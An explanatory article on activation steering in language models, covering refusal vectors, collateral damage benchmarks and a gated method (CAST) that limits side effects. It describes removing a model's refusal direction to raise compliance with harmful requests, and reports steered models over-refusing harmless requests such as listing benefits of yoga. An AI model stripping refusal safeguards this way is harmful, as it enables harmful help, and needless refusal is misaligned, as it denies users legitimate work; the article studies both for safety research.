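# Conditional steering and steering during training as ways to limit side effects in language models

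## What steering changes in a model and what it can damage

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while producing an answer. It requires no retraining or special prompt. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or less often, and to reduce habits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But an edit meant for one behaviour usually changes others too. These unwanted changes are called side effects or collateral damage, and conditional steering and steering during training are two ways to limit them.

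### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Each activation can be treated as a vector, or arrow, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

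Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the activation h. Each computes a new vector and adds it on (leaving aside a normalisation step):

h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

The residual stream is a running sum of vectors. According to *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), the input to layer l, counting from zero, is the sum of 2l + 1 vectors, made up of the token's starting vector and two from each earlier layer. Layer 16 therefore receives a sum of 33 vectors. Most steering methods edit this sum, which holds whatever the model has computed so far about facts, tone or grammar.

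### Getting a steering vector

The usual recipe is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, average the activations within each set, and subtract. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, built a refusal vector this way from 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones:

v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

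They computed this difference at every layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, which gave them many candidates. They kept the one that did best on separate validation prompts, where adding it had to produce refusals and removing it had to stop them, with as little other change in the model's behaviour as possible.

Averaging helps because the topics of individual prompts vary and mostly cancel out, while any consistent difference between the two sets remains. If the harmful prompts also happen to be shorter or more blunt, v will partly reflect length or bluntness too.

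Trait vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, come from the same subtraction. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which researchers write five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to the model). One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, and the averages are taken over the tokens of its replies.

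### Adding a direction and removing one

Once there is a vector, the simplest edit is to add it:

h' = h + αv

Here α is the coefficient, which sets the strength of the edit. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The other basic edit removes the direction altogether:

h' = h − (h·u)u

In this formula u is v rescaled to length one, and the dot product h·u measures how far h extends along it.

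Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that the average activation was (5, 5) on harmful prompts and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference between these averages is v = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8). Take a harmless prompt whose activation equals the harmless average, h = (2, 1).

- Addition with α = 1 gives h' = (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5). The harmless prompt now sits exactly where the average harmful prompt does. With α = 0.5 it would get halfway, to (3.5, 3).
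- For removal, h·u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Nothing remains along u, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

Addition shifts every activation by the same αv, whatever the prompt. Removal depends more on the input, because it leaves an activation with no component along u unchanged. But it can still move activations to values they don't normally take. In the example, the component along u is 2 for typical harmless prompts and 7 for typical harmful ones, and removal sets both to 0, which is normal for neither. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees the edited activation will be meaningful, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after the edit.

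### What happens when the edit is always on

Neither formula includes a rule for when to apply the edit. The default is to apply it to every input for as long as the model is in use, and a refusal vector shows what goes wrong. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added one to every input of Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, a small chat model, and asked it to name two countries that use the euro. The model replied that, as an AI language model, it was not able to provide the information. (Their vector was the main axis of variation among contrasting examples rather than a difference in means, but the edit was ordinary addition.)

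The model refused none of 500 harmless test prompts without the vector and 96.4% of them with it. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 45.8% to 100%, as intended. Across the seven models in the same experiment, always-on steering left the refusal rate on harmless prompts between 46.0% and 98.6%. The trade-off was worst for the larger Qwen 1.5 32B, which already refused most harmful prompts. The vector raised its refusals of harmful prompts only from 80.7% to 84.4%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 3.0% to 80.6%.

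The vector αv is the same for every prompt, so in the two-dimensional example it moves the harmless question about the euro from (2, 1) to (5, 5). Later layers then receive an activation typical of a harmful request and produce a refusal. Arditi and colleagues saw the same effect with their difference-in-means vector. Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

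### The kinds of damage

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Models do this even without steering, and *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The common test for over-refusal is XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones.

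Two other benchmarks measure the opposite failure, helping with harmful requests. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests. A classifier judges whether the model complied with each one, and the share it complied with is the attack success rate. StrongREJECT also scores how specific and convincing the harmful help was, so a reply that agrees to help but is useless gets a low score.

Steering can also reduce a model's knowledge or reasoning ability. Researchers mostly check this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across many subjects. The results vary widely. Goyal and Daumé tried five steering methods on four models and found no statistically significant loss on MMLU or on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, with one exception. A vector trained directly to make the desired replies more likely cut the MMLU accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 62% to 33%,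 and its GSM8K accuracy from 19% to 2%. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Gemma-2-9B-IT, steering by plain addition reduced performance on other tasks by 10–20% when it succeeded 30–40% of the time.

By contrast, *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) found average changes in reasoning below 2%. Part of the gap probably comes from steering strength, since its default setting excluded any edit that shifted the model's predictions on ordinary prompts beyond a fixed limit.

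A good MMLU score is weak evidence that a steered model still works. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six traits, and had another language model rate the replies for coherence. Coherence fell sharply as the coefficient grew, but MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. This is probably because picking an answer from four options requires very little writing, whereas incoherence shows up over whole paragraphs. Perplexity, a standard measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, did not reliably track the loss of coherence either. Steering a model towards an extreme trait reduced coherence sooner and more steeply than steering it away from one.

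The damage easiest to miss is a shift in a related behaviour that nobody thought to test. Siu and colleagues found that edits meant to reduce hallucination (making things up) also changed how often models agreed with left-leaning political opinions over right-leaning ones, moving Llama-3.1-8B to the right and Gemma-2-2B to the left. Removing refusal made models more sycophantic and made some of them worse at commonsense moral judgements. The researchers call such cross-effects entanglement and combine them into a single score.

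*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count of such shifts. The researchers steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as concision and thoroughness, and scored the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20–0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. The number of side effects also varied widely with the behaviour steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

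### Why one edit moves several behaviours

A popular explanation is that steering changes any feature whose direction overlaps with the steering vector and leaves perpendicular features unchanged. In the earlier example with v = (3, 4), suppose that the direction (1, 0) represents how formal the text is. The harmless prompt at (2, 1) measures 2 for formality. Adding the refusal vector v moves it to (5, 5), which raises its formality to 5, an unintended change. A feature along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, measures 1 both before and after the edit.

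Damage from steering is hard to avoid because a model's concepts don't all have their own perpendicular directions. A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, so a model that represents more features than that must let some overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks that had to compress many synthetic features into a narrower layer and then recover them. When only a few features were active at a time, the networks stored more features than the layer had dimensions, but the features interfered with one another.

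Superposition may explain the side effects of steering in full-sized language models, but this is still a hypothesis. Siu and colleagues offer it as the simplest account that fits their results and say they have not shown it. Showing it would require isolating the overlapping features behind a particular side effect and demonstrating that the steering vector disturbs them. Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage more narrowly, in geometric terms, as the expected squared change along directions other than the target. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this quantity had a very strong negative correlation with accuracy on six benchmarks (r below −0.9). That fits the overlap account, but a stronger edit would probably increase this quantity and reduce accuracy whatever the mechanism.

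There is also evidence that overlap explains only part of the side effects. Ong and colleagues tested whether the similarity between two steering vectors predicts how much steering one behaviour affects the other, and their best similarity measure explained 23% of the variation. Overlap is symmetric, but the side effects often were not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs where both were significant. They predicted side effects considerably better by modelling how an edit travels through the later layers, which suggests that much of the damage arises after the point of the edit. The vectors may also capture more than the intended behaviour because, as explained earlier, subtraction keeps every consistent difference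 between two sets of prompts. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

### Changing the weights instead

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that turn one layer's activation into the next. It does this by continuing the model's training on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Because updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, many researchers train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. They freeze each original weight matrix W and learn a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Fine-tuning also has side effects, and can give a model traits that its developers never intended.

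One way to limit the damage from steering is to restrict when the edit applies. For example, developers can add a refusal vector only when the prompt's activation aligns with a condition vector, a direction that marks harmful requests. Another way is to steer during training. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The idea, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

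## Measuring the damage and comparing methods fairly

Collateral damage is a difference between a steered model and the same model without steering. Researchers therefore have to run every test on the unsteered model too, or they will blame steering for faults the model already had. This baseline also shows how far a score can still move. In the SteeringSafety benchmark, Siu and colleagues found that their models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests before steering. Steering the models to refuse more could have lowered that figure by less than 5 percentage points, which is one reason they tested removing refusal instead.

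Researchers then need to test the behaviour they want to change, behaviours closely related to it, and unrelated abilities such as mathematics. The tests must also still work on a steered model. The benchmark's test of political opinions, for example, asks the model to answer with one of two letters, but in the runs with steering, Llama-3.1-8B gave neither letter 66.7% of the time. Counting those replies as political shifts would have confused a formatting failure with a change of opinion, so the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two letters.

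### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity is the degree to which an edit changes only its target. Goyal and Daumé divide it into three kinds. Suppose a developer steers a model to reduce over-refusal, so it will help a user who wants a realistic prop knife for a play.

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities. They measure this with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K.
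- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours stay the same. Here the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful, such as how to make a bomb.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also survive unusual or hostile inputs. The model should still refuse the bomb request when a user puts a jailbreak in front of it, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards.

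For each kind of damage, the measure is the steered score minus the unsteered score. A negative difference means damage when the score is an accuracy, but a positive difference means damage when the score is perplexity or the share of harmful requests the model complies with. The sign of those differences has to be flipped before combining the results.

Robust specificity is easy to confuse with whether steering still works on new kinds of prompts, which is tested more often. A vector can pass that more common test by reducing over-refusal on unfamiliar harmless prompts and still make the model more likely to answer a jailbreak.

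The same division works for other steering targets. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to trust a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had memorised. Here, control specificity means that the model still answers correctly from memory when it gets no document. Robust specificity means that it still answers correctly when given irrelevant or misleading text.

They also checked which kinds of specificity twelve earlier papers on steering had tested:

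| What the paper tested | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Only whether the text stayed coherent | 5 |
| Only scores on standard benchmarks | 2 |
| Benchmark scores and, in part, a related behaviour | 1 |
| Only a related behaviour | 1 |
| None of the three kinds | 3 |

None of the twelve tested robust specificity. Most claims that steering is safe therefore rested on general specificity, which is the easiest kind to test because the same benchmarks work for any target. Testing control specificity takes more thought because researchers must decide which behaviours are close enough to the target to be at risk. The missing tests matter in practice, since Goyal and Daumé found that steering against over-refusal made models easier to jailbreak even when they still refused ordinary harmful requests.

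### Formulas for effectiveness and entanglement

A benchmark with many tests needs a way to summarise them. Siu and colleagues use two numbers, both calculated from scores between 0 and 1. The first is effectiveness, which covers the datasets for the target behaviour:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

The division adjusts for how much room for improvement the baseline left. An increase from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half of the remaining gap, so effectiveness is 0.5. An increase from 0.20 to 0.30 is just as large but closes only an eighth of the gap, so effectiveness is 0.125.

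The second number is entanglement, which covers all the other datasets:

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − baseline score)² )

This formula doesn't adjust for the baseline. If it did, an increase from 99% to 100% would count as much as an increase from 0% to 100%, because both close the whole gap to 100%.

Suppose steering changes three off-target scores by −0.10, 0 and +0.02. The squares are 0.0100, 0 and 0.0004. Their average is about 0.0035, and its square root, the entanglement, is about 0.059. A plain average of the three changes would be only −0.027, because the small improvement would cancel part of the loss. Squaring prevents this and gives large changes more weight. If one score out of ten moves by 10 points and the rest stay still, entanglement is 3.2 points, whereas if all ten move by 1 point, it is 1 point.

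But squaring also hides whether a change was good or bad, so the researchers split the squared total into a harmful part and a beneficial part. In the example, the harmful part is 0.0100 out of 0.0104, or 96%.

They applied the same split to 990 off-target changes in their benchmark, leaving out political opinions, where neither direction counts as harm. Of these changes, 515 (52%) were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total, so they tended to be much larger than the beneficial ones. The one clear exception came when they removed refusal, where most of the squared change on tests of honesty and factual accuracy was an improvement.

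### Which tests detect the damage

The benchmark covers 18 datasets and three main models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers steered each model to remove refusal, reduce hallucination and reduce bias. In the default setting, they applied the steering to every prompt.

They compared five methods. DIM removes a difference-in-means direction at every layer. ACE removes it at one layer and then puts back the average amount found on the contrasting prompts. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, ACE would set every activation's component along u to 2, the harmless average, instead of 0. The other three add a vector, which is a difference in means for CAA and a main axis of variation for PCA and LAT.

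The table gives the entanglement in percentage points for each steering goal, again without political opinions:

| Area tested | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
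| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behaviours here are sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking. They changed most when the goal was to remove refusal or reduce bias, while moral judgement changed most when the goal was to reduce hallucination. Reasoning changed by about 1 point whatever the goal. A developer who removed refusal and then ran only reasoning tests would see a 0.9-point change but miss a 12.9-point change in social behaviours.

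Some of this contrast may come from the tests themselves. The model answered each multiple-choice reasoning question with a single token but wrote up to 64 tokens on the social tests, which gave it more chances to go wrong. Scores on a separate test of reasoning over long documents also changed little, by at most 6.1 points. But Llama-3.1-8B scored only 26.1% on that test before steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its score had little room to fall.

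The social scores are also less precise. Each test has about 110 prompts, so one changed verdict moves a score by 0.9 points. The language model that judged the replies also agreed with human raters less closely than the judges on other tests did. This noise makes entanglement look larger, because positive and negative errors don't cancel once they are squared. It is unlikely to explain the gap between 12.9 and 0.9, but it could explain small differences between the other areas.

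The benchmark doesn't cover every kind of damage. Its harmful requests are plain questions without jailbreaks, so a model could have low entanglement and still lack robust specificity.

### Comparing methods at equal effect

Entanglement usually grows with the strength of the edit, so comparing the damage from two methods is misleading unless both improve the target by the same amount. Suppose method A improves the target by 10 points with 1 point of damage at a coefficient of 1, and by 30 points with 9 points of damage at a coefficient of 3. If method B improves the target by 30 points with 5 points of damage, B is the safer way to get that improvement, even though A does less damage at a coefficient of 1.

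Dividing the benefit by the damage doesn't solve the problem. A scores 10 at its weak setting and B scores 6, so A still looks better. If damage grows faster than benefit, this ratio favours the method with the smallest effect. The SteeringSafety results probably include an example. On Qwen-2.5-7B, LAT had a ratio of 8.37 when reducing bias, while DIM had a ratio of 4.62 when removing refusal. Yet DIM closed more than half of the gap on its target, and no method closed as much as 20% of the gap on bias. The comparison is loose because the targets differ, but it shows that a method can have a high ratio and a small effect.

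A fair comparison runs each method over a range of coefficients and records the effect and damage at each one. Plotting damage against effect gives a curve for each method, so researchers can compare the damage at any level of effect that both methods reach. The curves may cross, in which case one method is better for small changes and the other for large ones. A method that never reaches the required effect is ruled out, even if it does little damage.

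Siu and colleagues instead chose one layer and one coefficient for each combination of method, model and target. They took the pair with the best target score on validation prompts among those within the default limit on changes to ordinary predictions. (The limit was a KL divergence of 0.1, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ.) This is a reasonable way to set up a single method, but it leaves the methods with very different effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen settings produced these attack success rates on the validation prompts when the goal was to remove refusal:

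| Method | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| ACE | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| PCA | 6.6% | 52.4% |
| CAA | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| LAT | 1.2% | 57.8% |

PCA and LAT appear almost unable to remove refusal with the limit in place, but both succeed more than half the time without it. They therefore looked weak because of the selection rule, and comparing their side effects with those of DIM at the default settings would mostly reflect how little they change the model's behavior. Removing the limit allowed stronger settings, but it often more than doubled entanglement for refusal and hallucination.

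This also affects the averages in the earlier table. At their default settings, CAA, PCA and LAT produced attack success rates below 7% on the validation prompts for all three models. The 12.9-point average for social behaviours includes these runs, which rarely removed refusal, so it probably understates the damage from removing refusal successfully.

The range of coefficients also matters. The benchmark tried only whole numbers from −3 to 3, and it most often selected sizes of 1 and 3, the smallest and largest nonzero sizes it tried. Better sizes may therefore lie below 1 or above 3. A gate adds another setting to choose. Siu and colleagues also tested gated versions, which a later section covers. Steering during fine-tuning is even harder to match because its coefficient acts on the training process. One solution is to calibrate the methods on a harmless trait first.

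### Steering compared with plain prompting

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents an evaluation suite that compares whole curves. The researchers tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, with 500 concepts in all. Another language model rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. For most methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 coefficients.

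They measured eleven side effects:

- Two concern the quality of the answer: its fluency and its relevance to the user's instruction.
- Four concern ability: MMLU for knowledge, SuperGLUE for language understanding, MATH for mathematics and IFEval for following precise instructions.
- Five concern safety and reliability: accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions, two measures of social bias, the attack success rate on harmful requests, and the refusal rate on harmless ones.

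The researchers combined the eleven scores by averaging how much each one worsened from the unsteered baseline, as a fraction of its range. A combined score of 0.10 means the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their range. Unlike entanglement, this average lets improvements cancel losses. The changes of −0.10, 0 and +0.02 from the earlier example would give 0.027 instead of 0.059, so numbers from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

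The main finding is that, on both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more clearly than plain prompting while also doing less combined damage. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a short instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's question.

The strongest competitor was A-PSR, which learns a vector together with a gate that varies its strength from token to token. On the 9B model it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with a combined side-effect score of 0.12. A smaller test with 50 concepts and English prompts shows how it compares with other methods on the same model. All three columns use scales from 0 to 2, and each method uses the coefficient with the best balance of the three scores in the main test:

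| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The difference-in-means vector had less than half the effect of prompting and did more damage on both measures, so we don't need to match the two at equal effect to compare them. The random direction hardly changed anything, so the damage from the other vectors isn't just the result of disturbing the activations.

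A-PSR, by contrast, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but also did more damage, so neither method is better on both measures. Prompting has no coefficient, so the researchers could not increase its effect to A-PSR's level and compare the damage there. The finding therefore does not show that prompting is always better. Someone who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give may still have reason to steer.

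Yang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on giving the eleven side effects equal weight. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often no other method dominated prompting. When every set of weights was equally likely, this was true in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When the draws favoured weights that put most of the importance on a few measures, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore reach a different conclusion.

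The ranking of steering methods also depends on the measure. The refusal rate on harmless requests often ranked them differently from the other measures, with weak or even negative correlations. Some weak edits raised MMLU scores on the smaller model. Reversing the direction of these edits removed the gains or turned them into losses, which suggests that the gains came from the particular concept and not from small disturbances in general.

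Side effects also grew when the prompts were in a different language. The researchers built their vectors with English data and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, most methods expressed the concept about as well as before, but the loss of relevance was larger for 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English. For the difference-in-means vector, the loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61. Testing only whether a vector still works on new prompts can therefore miss a large increase in damage.

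It is unclear how far the comparison with prompting applies to the uses of steering that matter most for safety. Every test involved adding a concept, often one unrelated to the question, so some loss of relevance was almost inevitable. The suite did not test removing a trait such as sycophancy, and telling a model to stop being sycophantic may work less well than telling it to mention a concept. Both models also come from the same family, and the researchers applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one. Some methods might do better if the layer were chosen separately for each method.

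## Building a trigger that decides when to steer

The strongest steering method in the comparison with prompting learned its gate and its vector together. Researchers can also build the gate separately, which lets them test what it detects and attach it to a different edit later. Lee and colleagues introduced one way to do this, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), in 2024, and researchers often use it as a baseline for newer gates. At each layer, CAST uses a steering vector v, which pushes the model towards refusal, and a condition vector c, which identifies the prompts to steer.

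### How CAST builds its gate

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect contrasting examples. For the steering vector, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 openings that refuse ("Sorry I can't") and 100 that comply ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 pairs. For the condition vector, another language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories. The researchers paired each one with a random harmless instruction.
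2. Extract the vectors. They ran the examples through the model and averaged the activations over the tokens of the opening (for v) or of the whole prompt (for c). They then subtracted the overall mean and took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. This gives one v and one c per layer.
3. Search for the gate's settings. These are the layer to check, the threshold, and whether the gate fires above or below it. The researchers tried many combinations on the training prompts and kept the one with the highest F1 score. They chose the steering layers and the coefficient by hand.
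4. Steer. The model compares each new prompt with c at the chosen layer and adds αv at the steering layers if the gate fires.

The F1 score combines the two mistakes a gate can make:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false triggers + misses)

A gate that fires on 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones has an F1 score of 160 / (160 + 10 + 20), or 0.84. The score depends on the mix of prompts, so a gate tuned on equal numbers of each can score much lower when harmful prompts are rare (see the next section).

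The gate is usually in the first half of the network because it has to run before the layers where steering happens. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the harm gate is at layer 7 and the steering happens at layers 15 and 17–24.

A principal component follows the largest variation in the data, whatever its cause. So c, like a difference in means, may partly reflect tone or subject, especially because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, and Lee and colleagues found that extra prompts soon stopped helping.

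### The gating formula

CAST adds one term to ordinary steering:

h' = h + f(s) × αv

Here s measures how well the activation h lines up with c. The switch f equals 1 when s is on the chosen side of the threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. When f is 0, the formula leaves h unchanged.

To get s, CAST first projects h onto c, which keeps only the part of h that lies along c:

projection = ((h·c) / (c·c)) c

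It then takes the cosine similarity between h and this projection, which depends on the angle between them but not on their lengths. Writing |h| and |c| for the lengths of the two vectors, this simplifies to:

s = |h·c| / (|h| × |c|)

(In practice, the researchers also squeeze each number in the projection to between −1 and 1, so the simplified formula is approximate.)

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, harmless prompts average (2, 1) and harmful ones average (5, 5). For simplicity, assume that c, like v, is (3, 4). The similarity to c is then 10 / (2.24 × 5) = 0.89 for the harmless prompt and 35 / (7.07 × 5) = 0.99 for the harmful one. With a threshold of 0.94, the gate fires only on the harmful prompt, and adding v moves it from (5, 5) to (8, 9). The harmless question about the euro stays at (2, 1) and gets a normal answer.

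Harmful prompts can have higher or lower similarity to c than harmless ones, because the researchers subtract the mean when they extract c but not when they check a new prompt. The search therefore has to try both directions of comparison. The harm gate fired above its threshold in four of the seven models they tested and below it in the other three. The best threshold also ranged from 0.031 on Qwen 1.5 1.8B to 0.558 on Zephyr Beta, so developers have to repeat the search for every model.

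The scores that a gate has to separate can be close together. *CAST*, an online demonstration by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, makes Hermes 2 Pro refuse legal questions by turning steering on when the similarity falls below 0.038. Four legal prompts scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and four general ones between 0.039 and 0.042. The model refused to write a short story about a dog when steering was always on. With the gate, its replies to the four general prompts matched the unsteered model's word for word over the 50 tokens it generated.

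The gate is less accurate than those eight prompts suggest. Its F1 score in the search was 0.829. A gate would get that score if, for example, it missed 17% of legal prompts and 17% of its firings were mistakes.

### A single check on the prompt

CAST checks the condition once, while the model is reading the prompt. If the gate fires, the edit applies to every token of the answer. IBM's CAST source code averages the prompt's activations at the gate layer (or takes the last token's), makes the comparison on the first pass through the model, and reuses the result on every later pass. In their main text, Lee and colleagues also mention conditions in generated text, but they confirm in the appendix that they checked only the prompt.

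Checking the prompt once per answer takes almost no compute, but it misses anything that appears only in the answer. Suppose a user asks for the next scene of a play, and the model writes accurate instructions for making a weapon into the dialogue. The request was harmless, so the gate stays closed for the whole scene. In a chat, the check on the user's next message may catch the problem, because the scene is then part of the prompt, but the user has already read the instructions.

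A false trigger also keeps steering on for the whole answer, even if the text turns out to be harmless. And averaging over the prompt could hide one harmful sentence in a long document, because its tokens contribute little to the average.

### The effect on refusal rates

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the gate. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused:

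| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always-on | Harmful, gated | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
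| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

(The paper's shorter summary table lists only "Qwen 1.5 Chat". Those figures belong to the 1.8B model.)

The gate removed nearly all of the over-refusal. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, whereas always-on steering had pushed them to at least 46% on every model. However, six of the seven models refused harmful prompts less often than with always-on steering, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The results were still comparable to those of safety-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

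A refusal rate can overstate the gate's detection rate, because the model may refuse a prompt that the gate missed. Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused every harmful prompt when steering was always on, so it should also have refused every harmful prompt that triggered the gate. Conditional steering raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7%. If the gate was equally likely to miss prompts the model already refused and prompts it didn't, the gate caught about 83% of harmful prompts.

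The figures are less certain because of how the researchers counted refusals. They counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". A reply that gave harmful help with a warning attached could therefore count as a refusal.

The harmless prompts were also easy, because they came from the same collection of everyday instructions that the researchers had used to build the gate and included nothing like the XSTest questions that only sound dangerous. The test therefore shows that CAST can separate very different kinds of prompt, but gives little evidence of control specificity.

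The CAST paper reports no tests of general capability, such as MMLU or perplexity, in its main text or appendices. Steering can't reduce a model's ability while the gate is closed, so any loss depends on how often the gate opens on ordinary tasks and how much damage the edit does when it opens. Other researchers have since tested the capability of models steered with CAST, and their results come later in this section.

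### Combining and reversing conditions

"Harmful" is a broad category, and a developer may want a model to refuse only some kinds of request. Lee and colleagues built separate condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They had a language model rewrite 1,300 everyday instructions to fit each category. For instance, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became a request for three aspects of copyright law. This kept the sentence structure similar across categories, so the vectors were less likely to reflect differences in style. To build each vector, they contrasted one category's prompts with those from the other four categories and the original instructions.

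Developers can join such conditions with "or". A rule might add the refusal vector if the prompt matches hate speech or legal opinions, with a separate layer and threshold for each check. But every added condition brings more false positives. If five conditions each fire on 2% of harmless prompts, and their mistakes are independent, the combined trigger fires on almost 10% of those prompts.

A rule can also subtract the refusal vector to stop a model from refusing a certain kind of request. When the researchers combined rules that removed some refusals with rules that added others, the added refusals generally became less reliable because the rules could conflict.

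Reversing the comparison makes the gate fire on everything except the target. A health assistant could then refuse any prompt that doesn't match the health condition. The reversed gate also worked on four kinds of request that the researchers had left out when building the vectors, including gambling and malware, since it only has to recognise what is allowed. But the assistant also refuses any allowed prompt that the gate misses, so a gate that recognises 83% of legal questions would make a legal assistant refuse the other 17%.

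In this reversed set-up, restricting a model to hate speech, which is useful only as a test, made it refuse other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did. Gates worked better for topics that were more distinct in meaning from the others, as measured by a separate model.

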